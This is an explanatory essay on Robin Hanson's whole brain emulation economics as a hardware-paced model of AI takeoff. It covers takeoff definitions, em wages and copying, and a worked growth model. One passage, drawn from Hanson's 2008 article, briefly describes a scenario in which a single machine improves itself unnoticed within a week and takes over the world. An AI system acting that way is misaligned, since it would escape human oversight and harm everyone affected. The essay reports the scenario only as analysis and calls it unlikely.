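# Whole brain emulation economies as a hardware-paced model of AI takeoff

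## Emulated minds, takeoff and the two kinds of limit

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular person's brain in software, closely enough that the software behaves and works as that person would. Nobody has done this for a human being, and it may prove impossible. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former AI researcher, has argued since the 1990s that the economic consequences would be fairly easy to foresee. Because software is cheap to copy, an employer with one emulated lawyer could have a thousand for roughly the price of a thousand computers. An economy that manufactured its own workers could grow far faster than any in history, limited mainly by how quickly its factories could make computers. In *The Age of Em*, a book-length study of such a world, Hanson (2016) calls an emulation an "em" and estimates that the em economy would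 double in size every few weeks.

Writers on artificial intelligence have used this argument when asking how quickly machines would change the world once they could do most human work. To follow them, readers need some vocabulary and need to know what the emulation scenario assumes.

### What an emulation consists of

In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a conference talk, Hanson (2012) lists three requirements for emulating a brain: a great deal of fast, parallel computing; a scan of brain tissue at fine spatial and chemical resolution; and a model of each type of brain cell that describes how the cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and how its internal state changes. Engineers would fit these models to the particular cells in the scan, connect them as the original brain connects them, and run the result. If the models are good enough, the emulation has the same input-output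 behaviour as the original brain, so it can hold a conversation or accept a job offer.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, adds a financial condition to these technical ones, which is that a project must have enough money to buy the computing. He described brain emulation as far beyond the capabilities of the time and possibly infeasible even in theory. The field is still at an early stage. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) assesses work on recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and building emulations with some form of body, and it concentrates on five commonly studied organisms. Methods that observe a whole human brain from outside the skull, such as fMRI and EEG, cannot pick out individual neurons or electrical spikes. A wiring diagram would not be enough either, because molecular features of the cells determine how strong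 a connection is and how readily a neuron fires.

### Porting a program nobody understands

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared brain emulation to porting software, which means moving a program to a new language or machine. He argued that programmers can port a program without understanding it, provided they understand the language it is written in. In a brain, the counterpart of the language is the behaviour of small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells). A team could rebuild a brain without knowing how it thinks if it could model each kind of unit and read off from a scan which units the brain contains, what state each is in and how they connect. In this comparison, building artificial intelligence corresponds to writing the program from scratch, which requires the understanding that porting avoids.

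The visual6502 simulator does something similar on a very small scale. It reproduces the behaviour of an old microprocessor from a description of its transistors and a simple model of what one transistor does. Its makers did not need to know how the processor carries out a calculation.

But a microprocessor, unlike a brain, has designers, and the writer Timothy Lee considered this difference decisive. In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, Lee (2011) first objected that programmers can port only software they understand in some detail. Hanson's proposal was closer to emulation in the computing sense, in which one machine imitates another. That works because the original machine's designers wrote a specification, which determines which details an imitation must reproduce and which it can ignore. Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, so modellers would have to guess which features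 of a neuron to leave out. Lee expected their small errors to accumulate across the whole brain, as errors do in a long-range weather forecast.

Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that brains, unlike the weather, evolved to process signals. A reliable signal processor has to keep its signals largely independent of whatever else is happening in the same material, so the features a modeller must capture should be a tiny fraction of the physical features present. As evidence he pointed to people who keep functioning after a blow to the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with neurotransmitters, and to some 200,000 users of artificial ears, which do not copy the physics of real ones. He also lowered the standard of success, arguing that an em comparable to a person on mild drugs could still do most jobs, which is enough for the economic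 argument.

Lee answered that Hanson now seemed to concede the need to understand the brain, and that detailed knowledge of proteins had not made protein folding computationally tractable. (AI systems have since become good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but they learn from known structures instead of simulating the physics of folding, so their success is only limited evidence that simulating neurons one by one is feasible.) By this point both men accepted that emulation requires knowledge of cells, and their disagreement had narrowed to whether that knowledge is enough. The artificial ear is rather weak evidence for Hanson, since it replaces one input organ and leaves an intact brain to adapt to the poorer signal. The weather comparison is also flawed because, as readers pointed out beneath Lee's post, a model that puts the rain on the wrong day can still produce realistic weather.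 An employer would want competent work from an em, and would hardly care whether the original person would have done it slightly differently. Whether emulation is feasible remains an open question, and Hanson's economics assumes that it is.

### When, how abruptly and how fast

Takeoff is the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human-level work to transforming the economy or far exceeding humans. Matthew Barnett compiled about a dozen usages of the word in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), after finding that people who argued for a "slow" or a "fast" takeoff often meant different things by it. Much of the confusion comes from conflating when takeoff starts, how abrupt the change is, and how fast growth is once the change is complete.

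In his book, Hanson estimates that cheap ems will arrive "within perhaps a century", but that start date could be badly wrong without affecting what he expects to follow.

Abruptness is how suddenly growth moves from the old rate to the new one. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise (reproduced in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would include several years unlike anything in modern economic history before the most extreme growth began. The researcher Katja Grace measures a jump in a technology by the years of earlier progress it replaces, so an advance that delivers at once what would have taken fifty years at the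 old pace is a fifty-year discontinuity.

The rate of growth afterwards is easiest to express as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimated that the world economy doubles about every 15 years, which is a little under 5 per cent growth a year. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times larger after one year. Cunningham's list of definitions includes a less extreme threshold, Tom Davidson's "explosive growth", which means growth above 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, an economy doubles in a little over two and a half years.

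These quantities can come in almost any combination. Hanson usually appears on the "slow" side of takeoff debates because he expected many AI projects to advance together, rather than one leaping past the rest of the world. Yet he also expected output to double within months or less. Ajeya Cotra writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she suspects many people who worry little about AI now expect human-level systems soon, but expect those systems to transform the physical world very slowly.

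The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the clock time between a roughly human-level system and one vastly more capable than all of humanity combined, rather than by economic output. He counted decades or centuries as slow and minutes, hours or days as fast. An em economy might never take off by this measure, because it could double its output every month without containing a single mind cleverer than the cleverest humans. Hanson's argument in IEEE Spectrum does not depend on how quickly machines become more intelligent. He argues that machines that do most important mental work about as well as people are enough for very rapid growth.

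### Waiting for machines or waiting for ideas

Most disagreements about takeoff stem from two opposed pictures of progress. In the hardware-paced picture, the speed of takeoff depends on how fast computing hardware becomes cheaper and more plentiful. Fabrication plants take time to build and prices fall over years, so an observer who tracks them can see much of the change coming. In the insight-limited picture, the computers are already good enough, but researchers still lack an idea, a better program or enough knowledge. Capability can jump when the missing piece arrives, because the machines needed to exploit it are already in place. This spare capacity is usually called hardware overhang.

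Hanson's 2008 article describes early versions of both kinds of limit. Some researchers held that human-level machine intelligence would follow soon after computers matched the brain's performance. Others, including the builders of Cyc, thought the limit was knowledge. Cyc's builders had spent 23 years entering millions of pieces of common sense into a database, largely by hand. They hoped the system would eventually have enough knowledge to read on its own, and would then learn faster as its knowledge grew. Still others hoped that a new Einstein would produce a general theory of intelligence, or that a series of inventions would lead to smarter and smarter machines, each helping to find the next invention. In the most extreme scenario, a single machine completes the whole series within a week, unnoticed, and takes over the world. Hanson found such scenarios interesting but thought them unlikely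 any time soon.

Recent writers have defined the second picture more precisely. Cunningham's collection of definitions includes Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers running on a fixed stock of computers improve their own algorithms. The better algorithms let the same computers run more researchers, who make further improvements. Cotra contrasts a fast view of this kind, in which automated AI research leads to vastly superhuman systems within months, with a slow view in which the feedback starts only after machines have also automated the physical production behind AI. Even on the slow view, the world could become unrecognisable within years.

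The limit on building the first working system may differ from the limit on everything afterwards. In his 1994 essay, Hanson assumed that adequate computers would exist before adequate models of brain cells. On that assumption, the first em depends on insights in neuroscience, but once it exists, making more ems depends on building more computers. A takeoff is hardware-paced if hardware governs its speed once it is under way, even if a discovery started it.

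### Measuring the hardware

An invented example helps with the remaining terms. Suppose that a machine able to run one em at ordinary human speed costs $100,000.

Price-performance is computing power per dollar of hardware. If a machine costs $100,000 and an equally capable one costs $50,000 two years later, price-performance has doubled. Sandberg uses one such measure, millions of instructions per second per dollar, to estimate when a project with a given budget could afford the hardware to emulate a brain.

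The hardware base is the total computing hardware available to a project or an economy at a given time. A firm with 10,000 of these machines can run 10,000 ems at human speed. It could instead run 1,000 ems at ten times that speed, if Hanson is right that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. The base can grow without any improvement in price-performance if the firm spends more. When spending and price-performance both rise, the effects multiply, so twice the budget at half the price buys four times as many machines.

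Learned AI systems, whose abilities come from training on data or by trial and reward, use hardware in two ways. Training compute is the computation used once to make a model, and inference compute is the computation used each time the model runs. If training occupies all 10,000 machines for 100 days, it uses a million machine-days. If a copy of the finished model then runs on one machine, it uses one machine-day per day. An em has no direct counterpart to training compute. Its makers have to scan a brain and fit the emulation's models, but the brain's abilities already exist as a result of evolution and a human upbringing.

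Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a firm doubles its machines while its programmers learn to do the same work with a third of the computation. Its effective compute rises sixfold, with a factor of two from the added machines and a factor of three from the better algorithms.

### Why emulation is the clean case

For ems, that second factor should stay small. An em's program is copied from a brain, and the people who copied it do not understand it well enough to write a better one. Hanson restricts his analysis to an early era in which an em is an opaque box. Nobody can extract the musical part of one mind and combine it with the mathematical part of another, or merge two copies that have diverged. *The Age of Em* allows only a limited set of useful tweaks. Engineers might still save computation by finding cellular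 details that the models can leave out, so software efficiency would not be strictly constant. But the main way to get more work out of such an economy is to run more ems or faster ones, and both take more computers. Few other scenarios for advanced machine intelligence hold the software so nearly fixed, which makes emulation the cleanest example of a hardware-paced takeoff.

In the 2012 talk, Hanson separated the conclusions that require emulation, such as workers who remember being human and who gossip and fall in love, from those that hold for any factory-made, copyable machine able to replace people in most jobs. He put the population explosion, the fall in wages and the economy that doubles every month or week in the second group. The limit on that growth is harder to apply to learned AI systems. Hardware limits the em economy's growth because em software hardly changes, whereas people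 can rewrite the software of a learned system, and the system may come to help them do it. It is therefore an open question whether growth with trained AI systems would also be extremely fast but no faster than the supply of computers allows.

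## How copying turns computers into workers

A firm can buy a thousand machines much faster than it can find a thousand trained people to use them, and without the people the machines add little. In his 2012 talk, Hanson said that a worker with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than one with 500. The time it takes to raise people and train them for a profession therefore limits growth. Ems would remove that limit, and Hanson first explained how in 1994, using the example of a lawyer.

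### A lawyer borrows to copy herself

Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who is already an em (he uses the word "upload") and does not mind whether the world contains more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy would start from scratch but with all of her training. Hanson supposes that she would agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. That would depend on whether the copy's wages, plus interest on any initial savings, covered some minimum standard of living.

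He then drops the assumption that the copy receives its brain and body as a gift. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, a copy can borrow the money for its brain and body and repay the loan from its wages. Suppose, with invented figures, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that a copy's loan repayments, power and cooling come to $10,000, and that the lawyer would agree to be copied if the copy had at least $5,000 a year left over. The first copy would have $90,000 left, which is $85,000 more than she requires. Each further copy pushes the wage down a little by adding competition, but lenders can go on financing copies until the wage reaches $15,000. By then many human lawyers have lost their work, although the world has more contract lawyers than ever, and a large fraction of them are copies of this one woman.

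A copy is an experienced adult from its first minute, so making the hardware is the slow step. Hanson concluded that the em population could grow "as fast as factories could generate new upload brains and bodies", provided that someone paid the factories. The hardware-paced view of takeoff is based on this conclusion. Funding should be easy to find at first, when an em earns many times what its computer costs. As wages approach that cost, lending becomes less attractive, and further copying depends on cheaper hardware or new work for ems.

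Some professions would have no trained em to copy. Hanson expected ems to enter these professions too, but more slowly, by borrowing to pay for their training as well as their hardware.

### What an em earns

Hanson later gave a general rule for wages in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. When manufacturers can make em computers quickly and in large numbers, he argued, the wage for each type of job must fall to:

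hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + extra pay

Hardware cost here means the cost of renting and running the computer hardware one em needs. The extra pay is whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. He specified two because a single qualified em could hold out for higher pay.

Suppose that the hardware to run one em costs $10,000 a year and that training an em for some trade costs $1 million. If 100,000 copies share the cost of training, each copy's share is $10. A copy that works for a year then costs its employer $10,010 before any extra pay, and training makes up about 0.1% of that. Halving the price of hardware would save $5,000 per copy, while halving the cost of training would save $5. In any trade with many workers, the price of labour therefore follows the price of computers almost exactly.

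The rule gives a different result for rare skills. If only 20 copies share the $1 million training cost, each has to recover $50,000, five times its hardware cost for the year. If each copy works for a single year, training and hardware cost the same per copy when there are 100 copies. An em economy would still have expensive specialists, but they would be expensive because few employers wanted them rather than because talent was scarce. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson argues that most of today's premium for being smarter or healthier than other workers would disappear, since employers could copy the most skilled ems as easily as any others. They would hire more lawyers relative to janitors than they do today.

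The extra pay is harder to estimate. Hanson estimates in the book that almost all wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities, once 1,000 scanned humans were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful tweaks to em minds. In the example, that allows a wage of up to about $40,000. The reviewer on Bayesian Investor asks whether ems would earn 50 per cent more than subsistence or only 1 per cent more, and suspects that Hanson means something nearer the first. The difference would matter a great deal to an em but less to the speed of growth, because if wages settle at some fixed multiple of hardware cost, they still halve whenever that cost halves.

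In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson finds that ems quickly dominate the economy once renting one costs substantially less than a human subsistence wage. Most humans then have to retire and live on their investments.

Asked at the 2012 talk whether falling wages implied a shrinking economy, Hanson answered that the number of workers would rise much faster than wages fell. If pay halves while the workforce quadruples, the total wage bill doubles. *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, extends the argument to the whole em era. Hardware is the main cost of em labour, so wages fall as computing gets cheaper. The em population grows even faster than the economy because total income rises while the machines that run ems get cheaper.

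### Many copies or fast ones

That comparison assumes that all ems run at the same speed, which they need not do. Hanson expects the rough proportionality between an em's speed and its cost to hold from a millionth of human speed up to at least a million times human speed. For a fixed hardware base, this gives a simple constraint:

number of ems × average speed = human-speed ems the hardware could run

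A firm whose machines can run 10,000 ems at human speed gets 10,000 mind-years of thought per calendar year, where a mind-year is one year as a single em experiences it. The total is the same if the firm uses that hardware to run fewer ems faster or more ems slower.

Speed is still useful for some jobs. An em that controls a small, fast machine must react quickly, while one that steers a supertanker can think slowly, which costs less to run. Speed also helps when work is hard to divide. In the 2012 talk, Hanson described a firm of 341 employees in which each boss has four direct reports. A single em running at 21 times human speed could replace the top 21 bosses and remove the need for meetings among them, so the firm would coordinate better at about the same hardware cost.

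In other jobs, speed would help little. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues. The first ems would mostly have human colleagues and would manage physical processes tuned to human speeds, so a much faster em would spend much of its time waiting. He expected high speeds to become useful later, once whole communities of ems had standardised on them. In *The Age of Em*, he lists as a common myth about growth the idea that fast minds alone would make the economy grow much faster. His point follows from the constraint above, since running ems faster adds no mind-years unless someone also adds hardware.

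Employers could get more work from a fixed amount of hardware by cutting rest. An em that works for eight hours and then rests for sixteen uses three times as much hardware per working hour as a copy that works for eight hours and then ends. Hanson thinks the saving is so large that most em workers would be such short-lived copies. But this threefold gain comes only once, and in an economy that doubled every month it would equal about seven weeks of ordinary growth. Some jobs would also need workers who last longer. When a reader asked why anyone would leave an em running after it had finished a task, Hanson replied on Econlib (2016) that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers.

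Slowing an em down saves money only until memory becomes the larger cost. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that an em running at half speed needs half the computing but about as much memory, because the contents of its brain must still be stored. Using figures on the brain collected by Grace's project, AI Impacts, Hanson estimated that memory becomes the larger cost at about one ten-billionth of human speed, within a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. At the middle estimate, an em whose computing cost $10,000 a year at full speed would need about a ten-thousandth of a cent of memory a year. Storing a trained worker would cost almost nothing, so an employer could keep copies of every specialist it might need and start them whenever computers became available.

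### Would enough people agree to be copied?

Most people would probably refuse to create copies of themselves that worked long hours for subsistence pay. Hanson accepts this but thinks it would hardly slow the process, because a few willing people could supply any number of copies. Lenders would look for capable candidates who were content with low wages, since they would be most likely to repay. After several rounds of copying, their attitudes would be the norm. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* applies the same reasoning to ems who would be deleted after a short task, arguing that those who did not mind would volunteer and outcompete the rest.

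Selection would also discourage unprofitable copying. Ems who copied themselves simply because they liked company would grow numerous for a while, but would end up with less wealth and fewer descendants than those who copied only when it was profitable. Hanson therefore expected ems to cut spending that did not make them more productive and to invest the money in whatever brought the best long-term return, including more copies. He did not expect them to become as poor as possible.

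A willing em might still prefer not to compete with copies of itself. Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan, and a clan could limit its numbers to keep wages up. A commenter on Overcoming Bias doubted that such agreements would hold, asking why an em would honour a contract that obliged it to choose deletion over a low-paid job. The objection is reasonable for copies that already exist, but a clan that controls its own copying can decline to make more. Getting rival clans to keep to the same limit seems harder. Hanson also expects some ems to be open source, meaning that anyone who pays for the hardware may run them. Other ems could then charge extra only for being better than the free ones.

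According to Hanson's summary in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan doubts that consent would matter. He thinks most humans would not regard ems as human and would decide for themselves which brains to copy. Hanson disputes that ems would all be slaves, but this makes little difference to the speed of growth, because an owner who paid no wages would still have to pay for hardware and would stop making copies when their work no longer covered that cost.

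### Could governments hold copying back?

In 1994 Hanson expected strong political resistance to ems, including outright bans. He argued that without a world government or firm international agreements, a ban would only delay the transition until some country allowed ems, and that even under a world government people might make copies in secret. He thought politicians would do better to tax ems and compensate the people who lost out. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without ems.

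Minimum wages would run into similar problems. Hanson told io9 that they could put a jurisdiction at a competitive disadvantage. He also said that the further the legal wage rose above the market wage, the more eagerly businesses would evade it by using hidden copies, until only draconian enforcement could maintain it. In his book, he accepts that strong global coordination could prevent mass copying, but thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage.

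In his review of the book, Caplan objected that even the most welcoming governments impose plenty of obstacles, and that even ordinary zoning could slow growth drastically. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that similar obstacles probably delayed the farming and industrial eras without stopping them. He granted that regulation would delay the em economy, but questioned whether every government would keep the obstacles when removing them might let its city or country quickly dominate the world.

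His reply works better against a ban in one country than against restrictions in many. A permissive city would attract customers and investment from more cautious neighbours, but it would still need computers, and a government that could not stop the copying of software might still be able to stop shipments of machines. Large hidden populations of ems would also need a lot of hardware, power and cooling, which are harder to conceal than a file. The need for hardware limits the growth of an em economy and also gives regulators a way to control it.

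### Is there enough work?

Copying the lawyer stops being worthwhile once clients have all the contracts they want at the going price. Hanson expected labour markets to need time to absorb ems, because jobs differ and each takes some learning. He also expected employers to respond to cheap labour by using more workers and fewer labour-saving tools. His paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models this balance between labour and machines formally.

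Bill Woolsey, a reader of Caplan's review, asked what ems would produce that doubled every month, and suggested that ever more virtual entertainment would soon be worth little. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces the means of subsistence, which for ems are computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communications. On this account, the demand comes largely from the ems themselves. Each pays for its hardware out of its wages, and many earn those wages by helping to make hardware for others.

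Growth therefore depends less on whether ems can do every job than on whether they can do every job involved in making and running computers. Hanson expected programmers to face competition from ems before janitors did, and an economy could grow very fast with human janitors. It could not if every new computer needed an hour of human work, because the supply of human hours would cap the number of computers. Caplan raised this kind of limit when he argued that if ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual pace.

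### Copies of a few people

In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Hanson conceded in 1994 that a large family of copies would think too much alike to do well in trades where creativity is prized, but he thought uniformity would help in other trades. A client who had dealt with one copy of a contract lawyer would know what to expect from the next, so the whole family could share a reputation.

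Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about how uniformity would affect innovation. Hanson expects most innovation to come from many small improvements, as in the past. Caplan thought ems were too alike for that pattern to continue, an objection Hanson said he could not follow in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. One possible reading is that a million copies of one engineer may find fewer distinct improvements than a million different engineers would. Copies would diverge as they took up different work, which should recover some of the lost variety, though nobody can say how much.

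Hanson also sees less reason to worry because he expects em growth to depend more on adding inputs, and less on innovation, than growth does today. That is plausible for most of what ems would make, but less reassuring for computers, whose price has to keep falling if wages are to fall with it. If cheaper designs depended on engineers who thought differently from one another, an economy staffed by a thousand clans could have too few of them.

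## Hanson's growth model and the price of hardware

If an em's pay follows the price of its computer, growth in an em economy should depend on how quickly computers get cheaper. Hanson modelled this in a short paper, first circulated as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) and later revised as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He changed a standard model of long-run growth as little as he could. With numbers he considered conservative, growth rises from 4.3 per cent a year to 45 per cent once machines can replace human workers. The model covers any machine that can do a person's job, including ems.

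### What goes into the model

Output depends on technology and three inputs:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Here Y is yearly output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour and M is ordinary computers. K is every other kind of capital, including factories and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If β is 0.5, for example, 1 per cent more capital raises output by about half a per cent. More of one input makes the others more valuable, so cheap computers normally raise the value of human work.

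Hanson's main change is to split labour into two parts, L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is labour by machines intelligent enough to substitute for it. A unit of machine labour costs P, the same as a unit of ordinary computing, and P falls over time.

In the model, general technology improves at rate a, the human population grows at rate n, and computers get cheaper at rate p. Nothing that happens in the economy changes these rates.

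Hanson also assumes that investors get new capital as soon as they pay for it, that capital never wears out, and that interest rates stay constant while growth is steady. To rule out growth that keeps accelerating, he assumes that the exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output.

### Why wages rise before they fall

While computers are expensive, nobody buys machine workers, and the computers people do buy complement human labour. A competitive wage equals what one more worker would add to output, αY/H, so wages rise with output per person. With Hanson's numbers, they rise about 2.8 per cent a year.

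An investor who buys a computer expects its earnings to cover interest on its price and the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper. It must therefore earn (I + p) × P per year, where I is the interest rate, P is the computer's price, and p is the yearly rate at which that price falls. As long as the human wage is below this amount, using a computer as a worker loses money. But wages are rising and P is falling, so the wage eventually reaches this amount. From then on, investors add machine workers until the two are equal, and the wages of both humans and machines fall as fast as the price of computers.

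Humans living on their investments could still get richer on average. If they kept a constant fraction of all capital, their income would grow with the economy.

Korinek and Suh (2024) find the same rise and fall in wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, which models machines taking over tasks in order of difficulty. Wages collapse once machines can do every task, but they can fall earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation, because labour then becomes too abundant for the available capital. This earlier fall cannot happen in Hanson's model, where new capital appears as soon as investors want it.

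### From falling prices to a growth rate

To find the growth rate, Hanson rewrites the production equation in terms of what each input earns. If g is the growth rate of output, this gives:

(1 − α − β − γ) g = a − α × (growth of wages) − β × (growth of the return on K) − γ × (growth of the return on M)

The minus signs mean that when an input gets cheaper, the economy uses more of it and output rises.

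The return on general capital equals the interest rate, which is constant, so that term is zero. The return on computers falls at rate p, so the last term becomes +γp. Only the wage term changes when machine workers arrive. Before then, wages grow at g − n, and afterwards they fall at p. Substituting these and solving for g gives:

g = (a + α'n + γ'p) / (1 − β − γ')

Before machine workers, α' = α and γ' = γ. Afterwards, α' = 0 and γ' = α + γ, because investors can now buy labour at the price of computers.

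Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. General technology improves by 1 per cent a year and the population grows by 1.5 per cent. Computer prices halve every two years, so p is about 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

Before: g = (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / 0.48 ≈ 4.3%

After: g = (1% + 0.27 × 35%) / 0.23 ≈ 45%

The time the economy takes to double falls from 16 years to 18 months. (The 45 per cent is also a continuous rate, and over a full year it compounds to about 57 per cent.)

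The numerator and denominator both contribute to the faster growth. Most of the labour term in the numerator now depends on a hardware price falling at 35 per cent a year, where it used to depend on a population growing at 1.5 per cent. The denominator shrinks from 0.48 to 0.23 because extra output can now pay for more workers as well as more capital, so any initial gain compounds more strongly. The number of machine workers grows even faster than output, at g + p, or about 80 per cent a year, and doubles roughly every ten months.

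These results are sensitive to the exponents. Hanson raised all three by 20 per cent and lowered general technical progress so that growth before the transition stayed the same. The economy then doubled in less than six months after the transition.

He expected readers to find such rates incredible, and pointed to his separate projection from the history of world growth. Its median forecast, which he called very uncertain, was that the world economy would begin doubling every one or two years around 2025. That date has passed without any such acceleration. This counts against the projection but hardly against the model, which sets no date and applies only once machines can replace most workers at a competitive price.

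### How much depends on cheaper hardware

Hanson did not publish results for other rates of hardware progress, but they are easy to work out from his formula. Only the two-year row in this table contains his own figures. The other rows are new calculations that change the rate of hardware progress and keep all his other numbers.

| Computer prices halve every | Growth before machine workers | Growth after | Doubling time after |
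|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.8% | 86% | 10 months |
| 2 years | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| 4 years | 3.6% | 25% | 2.8 years |
| Never (flat prices) | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |

If hardware prices stay flat, machine workers raise growth by only about one and a half percentage points. The economy can still copy its best workers without limit, but each round of copying adds less output than the one before, and nothing makes the next round cheaper. Nearly all of Hanson's acceleration therefore depends on falling hardware prices. Without machine workers, though, falling hardware prices raise growth only from 2.9 to 4.3 per cent. The large effect appears when labour, the economy's biggest cost, starts to fall in price as fast as computers do.

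The em economy in *The Age of Em* doubles every few weeks, much faster than the economy in this model. By the same arithmetic, doubling output every month with the 1998 numbers would require computer prices to halve about every five weeks. Reaching the later estimate requires either far faster hardware progress or returns that diminish much less.

### Jobs that stay human

Customers may still want some services only from people, perhaps because being served by a human carries status. Hanson represents this by letting α' fall from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero. After the transition, the economy then grows about 31 per cent a year and doubles every 27 months rather than every 18.

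A fairly small protected sector changes wages much more than it changes growth. Human labour keeps a constant 5 per cent of output, so wages rise with output per person, by almost 30 per cent a year, instead of falling.

This effect on growth is mild because Hanson's production equation gives an input the same share of output however scarce it becomes. If other inputs are poor replacements for human work, the share going to human work rises as it becomes scarce. Output then eventually grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input, as Trammell and Korinek (2020) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses such a model, in which a tenfold acceleration requires full automation. The 27-month figure is therefore a reasonable guide if people can largely do without the remaining human services, but far too optimistic if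 those services include something that every chip factory needs.

In a second version of the model, Hanson dropped the assumption that machines become able to do all jobs at once. Jobs differ in how much better humans are at them, and computers first take over those where the human advantage is smallest. The growth formula keeps almost the same form, but its exponents shift gradually as computers spread.

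The transition can still be quick. Suppose humans' advantage over machines is three times as large in a job three-quarters of the way up this ranking as in a job one-quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three-quarters in about four years.

A third version of the model separates hardware from software and human labour from education. Only hardware gets cheaper unusually fast, while software costs the same as other capital. The growth formula again has the same form, so Hanson's result does not depend on software becoming cheap.

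### When production makes hardware cheaper

So far, computer prices have fallen at the same rate regardless of what happened to the economy. This becomes strange once growth speeds up, because the world would be making and using vastly more computers without learning any faster how to make them cheaper. In the two years it takes for the price of a computer to halve, output grows by about 9 per cent before the transition and by nearly 150 per cent after it.

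Hanson tested the alternative with a simple form of learning by doing, in which technology improves with accumulated experience. General technology rises with total past output raised to a power φ, and computer prices fall with accumulated computer use raised to a power ψ. The stock of computers grows at g + p, so prices fall at p = ψ(g + p), which rearranges to p = ψg/(1 − ψ). (Hanson's paper prints p = ψg at this step, apparently by mistake, since his final formula agrees with the longer expression.) The growth rate becomes:

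g = α'n / (1 − β − φ − γ'/(1 − ψ))

Hanson chose φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89, which reproduce the economy's 16-year doubling time and the two-year halving of computer prices. With these values, each extra percentage point of economic growth makes hardware prices fall about eight percentage points faster.

Hanson then shifted a very small amount of work to machines by lowering α' from 0.25 to 0.241, which is less than 4 per cent of labour's role. This cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, while the same shift in the original model cuts it only to 14 years. If α' falls to 0.24, the denominator becomes negative and no steady growth rate exists. Instead, growth and hardware progress speed each other up, and the growth rate keeps rising.

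With these values the denominator is only about 0.09 even before the shift, so a small change pushes it below zero. The values also attribute the whole fall in computer prices to experience, when some of it may come from discoveries in other fields. For both reasons, the result should not be read as a forecast that growth will explode when machines take over one job in twenty-five. But the test does show that the basic model's growth rate is steady because Hanson takes hardware progress as given from outside the model. He did so deliberately, to keep peculiar features of the model from producing dramatic results.

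Other evidence also suggests that hardware progress responds to effort. In a later version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) note that the efficiency of semiconductors has doubled roughly every 18 months, while the research workforce behind it has grown only a fifth as quickly. If that workforce caused the progress without help from other industries, automating it could easily produce explosive growth. That assumption is doubtful, and chip research needs equipment and experiments as well as researchers.

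Some recent models include this feedback. In *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, investment in hardware research makes chips more efficient, up to limits that users can set. Faster growth can then pay for faster hardware progress, which cannot happen in Hanson's main model.

### Instant capital that never wears out

Hanson's assumptions about capital look more generous than his treatment of hardware prices. Real computers wear out, and chip factories take years to build.

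Adding steady wear to the model would not change its long-run growth rate. Investors would demand a higher return from each machine to cover the wear, so the economy would have fewer machines and less output. But the extra return would be the same every year, so it would drop out of the equation for growth rates. A fixed delay between paying for a machine and using it would likewise lower output without changing long-run growth.

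The delay from building factories matters during the transition. In the simplest version of Hanson's model, growth jumps from 4.3 to 45 per cent as soon as machine workers become profitable. An economy that had to build factories first would reach the new rate gradually. Costs that rise with the speed of expansion would be a bigger problem, because the stock of machine workers must grow by about 80 per cent a year after the transition. Hanson's model omits these costs, but *GATE* includes them for both computing and other capital.

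### Returns to scale

The most important assumption has the opposite effect. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling all inputs raises output by only about 70 per cent. He acknowledged that growth theorists often prefer constant returns, where doubling every input doubles output, since a second factory with a second workforce should produce about as much as the first.

With constant returns, the denominator of the growth formula becomes zero once machines can supply labour. Trammell and Korinek show this in a simplified version of Hanson's model that includes land. Because the supply of land is fixed, the other inputs together have decreasing returns, which allows a steady growth rate. Without land, continuing improvements in capital would push the growth rate up without limit.

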